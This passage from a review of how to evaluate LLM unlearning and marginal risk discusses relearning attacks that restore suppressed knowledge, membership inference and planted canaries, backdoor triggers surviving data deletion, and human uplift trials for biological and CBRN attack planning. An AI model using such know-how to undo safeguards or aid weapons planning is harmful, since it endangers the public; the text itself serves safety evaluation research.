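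Unequal starting scores cause a related problem, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids by comparing models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning. The difference of differences does not solve this problem by itself. In the invented case at the start, Team A's over-unlearned model scored 27% and the never-trained models averaged 41%. If relearning brings both to 43%, Team A's model gains 16 points and the never-trained models gain 2. The excess is 14 points, even though Team A's model ends up scoring no higher than models that never saw the documents.

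Those 14 points could reflect the return of ordinary biology knowledge that unlearning had disrupted. Evaluators should therefore compare final scores as well as gains. Hidden knowledge is the better explanation when the unlearned model overtakes the never-trained one. For example, in Chen and colleagues' results, the RMU model finished at 0.742 after training on both sets, compared with 0.071 for the never-trained model.

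### Models that resist learning more than a filtered one

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that a model can be more resistant to relearning a subject than a model that was never trained on it. A never-trained model might seem to set the limit on how slowly knowledge can return, because it has to learn the subject from scratch. The resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to retraining encouraged that view.

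They pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters and, like Rathi and Radford, chose medicine as the subject to remove. They first filtered out the most medical documents, about 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed documents harder for the model to predict. This is gradient ascent, the same simple method that damaged the TOFU model, but here ordinary pretraining continued between these steps.

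To measure resistance, they trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Model with about 1 billion parameters | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by document | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtered by token | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

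The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at the largest size. Glarou and Jaggi used one pretraining run for each model, repeated the relearning with three seeds, and changed some settings for the largest model, so the exact trend is uncertain.

Before relearning, the RMU model was worse than DETER's at predicting the answers to medical questions, yet it needed only a fourteenth as many training tokens. A worse starting point therefore does not explain why DETER's model needed more training. Something about the model makes medicine slower to learn, but Glarou and Jaggi do not know what. DETER also had modest side effects. Its model was worse than the filtered model at biology questions and slightly worse at predicting general text.

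Even the largest of these amounts, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning through some 300 million tokens. The difference is probably largely due to how relearning was measured. A model can get better at predicting PubMed papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about dangerous biology. At the end of the longest relearning run, DETER's largest model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

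Unlearned models do not always resist relearning more than models that never trained on the data. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture. Every unlearned model relearned less than a model retrained without those pictures on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. Each result comes from a single run, with 128 generated images per measurement.

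When a model relearns the forget set more slowly than a never-trained model, its excess gain is negative. The never-trained model already has no knowledge of the forget set, so the slower relearning must come from some other change, such as damage or deliberately added resistance to relearning. A developer who promised to match a retrained model has then failed to do so, though slower relearning is an advantage if the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

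Resistance also makes an excess gain of zero harder to interpret. If hidden knowledge adds 15 points to an unlearned model's gain and slower learning subtracts 15, its gain will match that of a control model that never saw the data. An evaluator could separate the two effects by inventing new facts in the same subject and teaching them to both models. Neither model can have hidden knowledge of those facts, so any difference in how quickly they learn them measures resistance alone.

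## What can be shown when no comparison model can be trained

Relearning tests use models that never saw the data as controls, and researchers can train those only at small scale. For the largest commercial models, nobody outside the developer can train such a control, because the data and the training recipe are secret and the compute costs too much. An author who suspects that a company trained on a novel can examine only the finished model. The available methods replace the missing control with an assumption, such as that a string was drawn at random or that the training data were shuffled.

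### Why membership inference falls short of proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on a text x. The author has to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent developer. To define innocence, they imagine that the developer collects a dataset D containing x, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The false-positive rate is:

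FPR = P(the test flags x, given a model trained on D without x)

This probability is taken over all the models that training without x could produce. The author has one model, which may be one of them, and cannot train more.

Testers usually keep the one model and count how often the test flags other texts that they know to be non-members. This doesn't measure how often the test would flag the text x in models trained without it. Suppose half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x, while every model has a loss of 1 on all other non-members. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x in half of the models trained without it, yet its measured false-positive rate on the other texts would be zero. The example is artificial, but LiRA's error rates on real images also differ from one image to the next.

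Taking members from just before the training cutoff and non-members from just after it avoids most of the distribution shift described earlier, but Zhang and colleagues also raise three objections to this method. It works only for texts published shortly before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may be wrong, since some developers add later data without announcing it. And the developer may have copied the source a year before the cutoff, so that none of the suspected members were in the training data. The test would then fail even if the developer had used the author's older work.

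### Publishing a text changes the rest of the data

Pratyush Maini and others proposed a method called dataset inference, which compares a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. The drafts cannot have been in the training data, but they are usually less polished, so a model might assign the final version a higher probability without having trained on it. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to solve this by training a text generator on the author's documents, using its output in place of drafts, and correcting for remaining differences.

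The main objection of Zhang and colleagues is that publishing a text affects what other people write, and better drafts would not answer it. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. A developer who removed every excerpt of the books from the training data would still train on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. The model would assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, even though it was trained on neither. A fair comparison would require rewriting the web as if the other name had been chosen, and then retraining the model.

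Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much related text can matter. They repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The official model, trained with the same seed, served as the counterfactual.

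Inserting an arXiv paper into the training data once made its tokens about 2.3% more probable, on average, relative to its partner. But the partners also became about 4.3% more probable, even though neither model had trained on them, apparently because the model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Someone who only compared the two models would have attributed the whole rise to membership. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with non-members from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

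In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present an add-on for existing attacks that they say guarantees a limit on the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Such guarantees normally assume that the tester has non-members resembling the innocent candidates, which is the very assumption the objection disputes. A test held to such a limit can also fail to identify any members. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard method of this kind, with a 5% limit and the exact counterfactual as reference, their main test identified no members even when half the candidates were members.

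*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that someone can reverse a membership test's result by altering other training texts, without changing whether the text in question was used.

### Planted strings and the rank test

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One comes from planting a random string, often called a canary, before the developer collects the data:

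1. The author draws one string at random from a list of equally likely ones and hides it in the text, for example in a part of a web page that browsers do not display.
2. Once the model is released, the author measures its loss on every string on the list.
3. The author ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest and looks up the position of the planted one.

If the developer never trained on the page, the model's ranking of the strings doesn't depend on which one was drawn, so the planted string is equally likely to land in any position. With N strings on the list, the chance that it lands in the top k is k/N, or less if there are ties. For one planted string on a list of 1,000, the false-positive rate is 0.1% for first place and 1% for the top ten. These rates hold even if the model ranks one string unusually high for some unrelated reason, because the author had only a 1 in 1,000 chance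 of drawing that string.

An author can also plant several strings and combine the results. If three pages each contain a string drawn from its own list of 1,000, the chance that all three rank in the top 100 is 0.1³, or 0.1%, the same as the chance of a single string ranking first. But an author who tries ten ways of scoring the strings and reports the best could raise the false-positive rate for first place from 0.1% to as much as 1%. The author should fix the scoring method in advance and keep a dated record of the list and the draw.

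Instead of retraining, the method relies on the assumption that the draw was random and influenced nothing else in the training data. A meaningless string that no reader sees easily satisfies this assumption. But if another website copies the page along with the hidden string, the developer may have trained only on the copy. The method also cannot be used on anything already published, and a developer's filters may remove hidden text or gibberish.

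A poor rank is weak evidence that the developer did not use the page, because models often fail to memorise planted strings. Made-up sequences that appeared ten times in CroissantLLM's training data were almost undetectable. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that strings of rare tokens left the strongest trace, followed by model-generated text and then random tokens. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, synthetic texts gained more than twice as much probability as real documents on average, but their scores varied so much between runs that the AUC was only 0.645, compared with 0.767 for real documents. An author can therefore infer little from a planted string's rank about how well the model remembers the article around it.

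Coin flips can also make ordinary text usable. An author with pairs of comparable unpublished essays could flip a coin to choose which essay in each pair to publish. A model trained on none of the essays would have a 50% chance of ranking the published one higher in each pair, and a 4.6% chance (378/8,192) of doing so in at least 10 of 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues, using a near-perfect reference model, found that the inserted document ranked higher in 85.4% of pairs. The Harry Potter problem returns, however, if other people quote or discuss the published essays.

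### Watermarks and recitation

A watermark works like a planted string spread through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the author writes or rewrites the text with software that slightly favours green ones. A model trained on this text picks up a faint preference for green tokens, which a tester with the key can look for. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The drawback is that the author has to let software choose some of the words.

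The third kind of evidence is recitation, the only one of the three available for texts that are already public. If a model continues a short prompt with a long passage from a novel, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and there are two plausible choices for each of the next 20 words. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, plausible continuations, so the rate is about 0.1%. With 50 such words, it is about one in a trillion.

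That estimate treats all continuations as about equally likely, which fails for formulaic text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this by collecting passages that a model could complete word for word, removing every training sequence that shared a run of n tokens with them, and training a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages, either because shorter fragments remained in the data or because the passages were easy to predict. In a replication of this line of work, a model trained by Bordt and Pawelczyk completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. Recitation of a long, unusual passage is still strong evidence that the model learned from that passage or close variants of it, but it does not identify the source document.

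### Hubble's paired models

Planting text at random is most informative when someone also trains the model without it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* and released the models, so other researchers can download a model that was never trained on the planted text instead of training one themselves. The main set has eight models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each size and corpus, they trained a "standard" model and a "perturbed" one, whose data also include book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. The project took about 200,000 GPU hours.

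Wei and colleagues assigned each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts that appeared zero times serve as non-members, with no distribution shift. These are the highest AUCs from four common attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
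| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Memorization depended on when the texts appeared as well as how often. When they appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. Placing them only in the last quarter led to stronger memorization than spreading them throughout.

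Hubble also provides an unlearning test on pretraining data, whereas most such tests use fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues took texts that had appeared 256 times and tested whether three unlearning methods could remove half of them while keeping the rest. The target was to match the standard model on the first half and the perturbed model on everything else. The standard model could not be the target for everything, because it had not been trained on the texts to be kept either. None of the methods met the target, and all of them damaged what the model had learned from the texts to be kept.

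Planting so many texts in one run might make them affect each other. Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models with one category of text each and got results that matched the combined run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run, altering 1.8% of the tokens, and also found little interaction. Sharing a run saves a lot of compute, but their comparison model, the public OLMo-2-1B, was trained on more tokens than theirs, so the two differ in more than the experiments.

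### Using the order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which creates a natural experiment. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang and colleagues used it to compare texts from before and after the point in training where a copy of the model was saved. This method does not require retraining, but it assumes that the shuffle was random.

The Pythia test used the copy saved at step 97,000, with non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which complete the first pass through the data. The test of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used step 400,000, with non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000. The Pythia attacks were indistinguishable from chance. The OLMo results were similar, with five attacks having AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521 and a standard error of about 0.013. The highest AUC, for ReCaLL, is about 1.6 standard errors above chance.

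The design may make attacks look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues drew Pythia's members from all training steps up to 97,000, so the model had seen the typical member nearly 50,000 steps earlier. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, the effect of seeing a document once had fallen to about a fifth of its peak after 12,000 to 16,000 further steps. Drawing members only from the last few thousand steps would rely on the same assumption and give the attacks a better chance of identifying them.

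*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, for whether one company's model is secretly derived from another's. The owner of the original model measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of the original's training texts, then correlates these probabilities with the texts' positions in the training order. Because a model's memory of its training texts fades, a derived model should assign slightly higher probabilities to later texts. The training order is shuffled at random, so an independent model would show a correlation only by chance, and the owner can calculate exactly how likely that is. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of just 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo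 models, and in all but six cases the probability of the observed correlation arising by chance was around one in 100 million or lower.

This is convincing evidence about a whole training run, but it cannot show whether a model trained on one particular book. Both methods also fail if the training order was not random. Many developers now train in phases and save their best data for last, so texts from different phases differ in kind. Comparisons therefore have to stay within one phase, and making them requires knowing the exact training order, which few developers publish.

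### Comparing two halves of a forget set

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test of unlearning that needs no retrained model. They reason that images used in training shape the same weights, so the model's internal activations on them should be statistically related, while its activations on new images should not be. The test splits a set of images into halves X and Y of n images each, pairs them up, and calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

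HSIC(X, Y) = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables of how similar the activations are to each other, one table for each half, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if images that resemble each other in one half are paired with images that also resemble each other in the other half. The tester shuffles one half 200 times to get 200 values, then checks whether these values look more like those for known training images or those for known new images.

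On retrained image classifiers, where the right answer was known, the test's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of training sets found, varied widely. It was between 0.97 and 1.00 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100 but fell as low as 0.45 for a simpler network on CIFAR-10. Half of the sets came from the training data, so if those sets count as the positives, labelling every set "training data" would score 0.67. Several of the reported scores are below that.

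The results for unlearned models are harder to accept at face value. These are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images forgotten:

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images | Samples of forgotten images classified as new |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 83.2% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 53.8% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 51.8% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 4.4% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the random-label method works well and that Unroll, which had looked successful by the usual measures, does not. Accuracy alone is evidence against Unroll, which scores six points above the retrained model. But it is almost as strong evidence against the random-label method, whose model labels the forgotten images about as accurately as the retained ones. The new test and the comparison with the retrained model therefore give conflicting results for the method that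 scores best on the test.

The theory behind the test also has a gap. The proof treats images drawn from the two halves as independent, which cancels the influence of all the other training data. The same step would also cancel the influence of the tested images, so the predicted value would be zero for both training images and new ones. Because the tester pairs the halves at random, paired images have no real link to detect. The test's values probably reflect how tightly the activations cluster within each half. This clustering can differ between training images and new ones, but it may change for reasons other than forgetting.

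The test also needs a baseline of reference images, some known to be in the training data and others known to be new, and all of them must resemble the forget set. An auditor who works with the developer could get these images, but an outsider usually could not.

### Older models, partial retraining and small models

A tester can sometimes use a model that predates the text as the comparison. Phi-1.5 worked for TOFU's invented authors because nobody had written about them anywhere else. A model that predates a real novel also predates its reviews and everything else written in those years, so differences between the two models may come from that material as well as from the novel.

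Banaei and colleagues measured how much a poorer comparison model costs. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection of documents, at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Comparison model | What it lacks or changes | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, same seed | Inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Official run, different seed | Inserted documents, data order | 0.745 | 14 |
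| Copy saved before the final stage | The whole final stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Without a comparison model, a plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.519. A model retrained with another seed was nearly as good a comparison as the exact counterfactual, but it used the same data mixture, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. Even comparison with the exact counterfactual identified only 3.8% of single documents at a 1% false-positive rate, so the lack of a comparison model is often not the main obstacle to detecting a document seen once.

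The experiment also shows that a comparison model can be made with far less compute by repeating only the final stage of training, which is little more than 1% of the total for OLMo 2 1B. This gives a true counterfactual only for texts that were absent from the earlier stages, and the developer must release the data and the model saved before the final stage. The comparison can still be informative about a finished product, since 89% of the average effect remained after Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training.

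For a closed model, the last resort is to train a small imitation with and without the text and assume that the large one behaves similarly. This is risky because the imitation's smaller size and smaller corpus may cause opposite errors, and nobody outside the company knows which is larger. In the Hubble models, those with 8 billion parameters memorised more than those with 1 billion at the same number of copies, so a small imitation may understate memorisation. But models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised more than those trained on 500 billion, because each inserted text made up a larger share of the data, so an imitation trained on a small corpus may overstate it.

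## Which baseline fits which claim

Developers make four claims that people often confuse: that a model no longer carries the effect of someone's data, that it has lost a capability, that it is safe enough to release, and that it adds no risk beyond what already exists. Each claim needs its own baseline because one can be true of a model while another is false. For example, comparing two small models, one trained with a novel and one without, can help an author argue that a large model learned from the novel, but it wouldn't help a regulator determine whether the large model could help someone build a weapon.

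### Reserving "unlearning" for deletion

Yoon and colleagues blame part of the confusion on the word "unlearning". Researchers use it for deleting the effect of data, training a model to refuse, overwriting a fact, scrambling activations and filtering answers. Yoon and colleagues would keep the word for deletion, which has a precisely specified forget set and is judged against a model retrained without it. They would call the other goals suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, and judge each by its own stated aim.

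Their main reason is that the other goals depend on policy decisions. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. If the model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, the developer has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. These decisions can't be made from the training data alone. A request to delete certain files doesn't require them, because the model should simply behave like one retrained without those files.

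By this standard, the four benchmarks they examine measure different things:

- **TOFU** fits the definition, since it has a known forget set and a retrained model. But several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as success.
- **MUSE** fits in part. Its privacy test uses the retrained model as the baseline, but its tests of recitation and knowledge treat less overlap with the original text or answer as better.
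- **RWKU**, which tests the removal of real-world knowledge, has no retrained model. It measures how well suppression holds up against varied and adversarial questions.
- **WMDP** does not start from a defined part of the training data. It measures whether a model does worse on hazardous subjects, which may support a claim about capability but not one about deletion.

A test of deletion also has to include problems outside the forgotten examples. Suppose a developer trained a model on maths solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and then has to unlearn them. A model trained to refuse those particular questions would pass many current tests. But the solutions may have made the model better at maths in general, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. If the original model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions solves 55%,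 the unlearned model should solve about 55%, because a score of 70% would mean the developer had kept the benefit of the data.

Poisoned data is a clearer case, because the attacker wanted the model to learn a hidden trigger, not to memorise the poisoned examples. An evaluator therefore has to test the trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even though the forget set contained only poisoned examples.

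Their definition requires an unlearned model to lose any useful ability that the retrained model lacks, and they accept this awkward consequence. A method that preserves the gain in maths may be valuable, but they would not call it unlearning.

Retraining a large commercial model is usually impractical, so critics could fairly ask what use the definition is. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal does not change because it is hard to reach. A developer can either use a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before the forget set was introduced, and explain what it leaves out, or make a more modest claim. Yoon and colleagues seem to care more about the baseline than the word, since they consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each has its own baseline.

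### When the retrained model is itself dangerous

Matching a retrained model doesn't show that an unlearned model is safe, because the retrained model may itself be dangerous. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set, since the same facts can appear elsewhere in the training data. They consider this irrelevant to deletion, and for privacy or copyright they are largely right. Someone who asks a company to delete a file isn't asking it to delete every other document that mentions the same fact. But hazardous knowledge is just as dangerous when the model learned it from a document outside the forget set.

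Two earlier cases show that successful deletion can leave a model unsafe. Retraining an image classifier without the known poisoned images left the backdoor largely intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose later-stage training excluded security data, still solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks. Perfectly unlearning that data from the version trained with it would produce a model that also solves about 81%, so even complete deletion would be a weak safeguard against hacking.

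A claim that a capability has been removed covers a whole subject, so the closest baseline is a model pretrained without that subject. But such a model can still use a dangerous document that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking often prevents this, so a developer worried about misuse might prefer it, even though the resulting model doesn't match one that never learned the subject.

Suppression is most useful where the developer keeps control of the model. Users who can only send the model questions cannot run the ten-sample fine-tuning that undid RMU, but anyone with modest equipment can once the weights are public. Evidence for suppression should therefore come from attacks that the expected users could carry out, and should include how much effort each attack took. The model's similarity to one that never learned the subject matters much less.

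Yoon and colleagues say non-disclosure is often sufficient when the aim is only to control a model's outputs, but they object to a developer presenting it as deletion. A safety researcher could share that objection and still choose suppression.

### Safe enough, or no worse than the others

A claim that a model is safe enough is about absolute risk, the total risk it poses, while a claim that it adds no risk is about marginal risk, the change relative to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, a company's previous model and a competitor's model. They note that absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them.

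The choice of baseline can reverse how a score is interpreted. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 48.5% for the company's open-weight model, Beam, on a test of routine laboratory knowledge. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, so guessing would score below 7%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam's score is well above that but unremarkable among open models, which anyone can already download. It ranked eighth of 13, behind models including Kimi K3 at 59.3%.

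Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model could receive that rating even if all of those models were dangerous.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, considers both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI trained versions of the models to bring out their most dangerous abilities. For absolute risk, the baseline is OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level, and these versions scored lower than o3. For marginal risk, the baseline is the best existing open-weight models, which these versions matched or slightly exceeded on biology tests.

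To show that a model is safe enough, a developer needs to decide before testing what level of capability or harm is unacceptable. Comparing the model with a never-trained model or a competitor's model can't determine that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and sets out tiers of capability that could contribute to such harm. It also treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better techniques may reveal more.

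### Trials of people with and without a model

Marginal risk depends on uplift, which is what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who are given a model with people who have only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without access to models, and another 47 with technical training worked in one condition each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5.

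On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts using only the internet. But novices did not always use the models well. On the same laboratory test that Reflection AI used, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone averaged 49.2%. A model's benchmark score can therefore be a poor estimate of how much it adds to a person's ability.

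The results were quite different for hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers turned off. The novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), although this difference could plausibly be due to chance.

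The trial does not rule out an effect from the models. The ratio of the two completion rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, and the low rates left the trial with little statistical power. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

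The result may also already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) rechecked the participants' notebooks for a task that required assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, though the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

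*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The gap between the two trials above supports this warning. The review adds that uplift depends on who gets the help. A state weapons programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a novice.

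Amazon's trial covered more kinds of weapon but assessed only written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used ordinary web search, another used an unreleased model, and a third planned with web search on one day and revised the plan with the model on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

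Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount of at least 10% of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Yet experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as containing expert-level instruction. The model crossed the threshold for concern in chemistry when judged by the quality of its help, but not when compared with web search. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model then fell below its thresholds.

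The test for revised plans has no control in which people revised a plan with web search alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a second day of work, much as an unlearned model can improve through new training without recovering old knowledge. Requiring improvement in new plans as well protects against such false alarms, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss, so the study does not establish that there is no uplift for the other three kinds of weapon.

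### Whether the baseline should move

In all three trials, the control group had internet access but no AI models. Hong and colleagues also blocked the AI summaries in search results, and only four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools. These conditions are closer to the world before chatbots than to the one in which companies now release new models. Reflection AI compares Beam with other current models, but its biology benchmarks test the models by themselves, so they don't measure how much Beam would help a person who already has one of the others.

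The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses baselines from fixed years. A model reaches "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats relative to a "baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

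OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules and uses alongside the older document, keeps the 2021 date in the second of its three tiers. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no date. That tier's baseline will therefore change as search engines add AI answers, while the 2021 baseline stays fixed.

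The objection to a moving baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time with the internet alone, and developers ignore any increase below three percentage points. If ten new models each raise the success rate two points above that of the best existing tool, all ten pass, and novices will succeed 25% of the time. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They found that at least six of 13 published company frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a regulator would relax an airline's safety rules because a rival airline had caused more passenger deaths.

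The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a release decision can change. If a freely available model already gives the same help, withholding another one may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave roughly this justification for their policies. OpenAI also promised to disclose any relaxation of its safeguards made for this reason, and to keep them stronger than those of the developer whose model prompted the change.

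That defence works only if the company has judged the competitor's abilities and safeguards correctly, which is difficult from outside. It also assumes that another similar model adds no harm, but accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users, and someone could combine two models with different strengths. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recognises part of this, describing staying within the existing range of dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether its Inkling model would make those capabilities easier to use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparison with existing tools but warns that the comparison cannot show how much harm people will do later by fine-tuning a released model.

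A fixed baseline captures small increases in risk that add up across releases, but it becomes harder to use each year. Evaluators can't give a control group the internet of 2021, and blocking AI tools only approximates it, because websites have changed and people have learned from AI since. Almost any capable new model will also beat the tools of 2021, so the comparison is little help in assessing a particular release. Developers would do best to compare each model with both a fixed baseline, to show how much risk has risen in total, and current tools, to show how much the new model adds.

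| Claim | Baseline | Required evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person's data was deleted | Several models retrained without the data | The unlearned model falls within their range on membership tests, forgotten examples and derived capabilities | Treating a refusal or a chance-level score as deletion |
| This capability was removed | A model pretrained without the subject | Similar scores on written and multiple-choice tests, and no sign of hidden knowledge when both models get the same retraining | Treating 25% on a four-option test as proof of removal |
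| This model is safe enough | A level of capability or harm fixed before testing | Strong attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and defeat the safeguards stay below that level | Matching a never-trained or rival model that is itself dangerous |
| This model adds no risk | People using current tools, and people using the tools of a fixed earlier date | A trial large enough to rule out any increase above a limit set in advance | Treating a non-significant result as no uplift, or ignoring many small increases |
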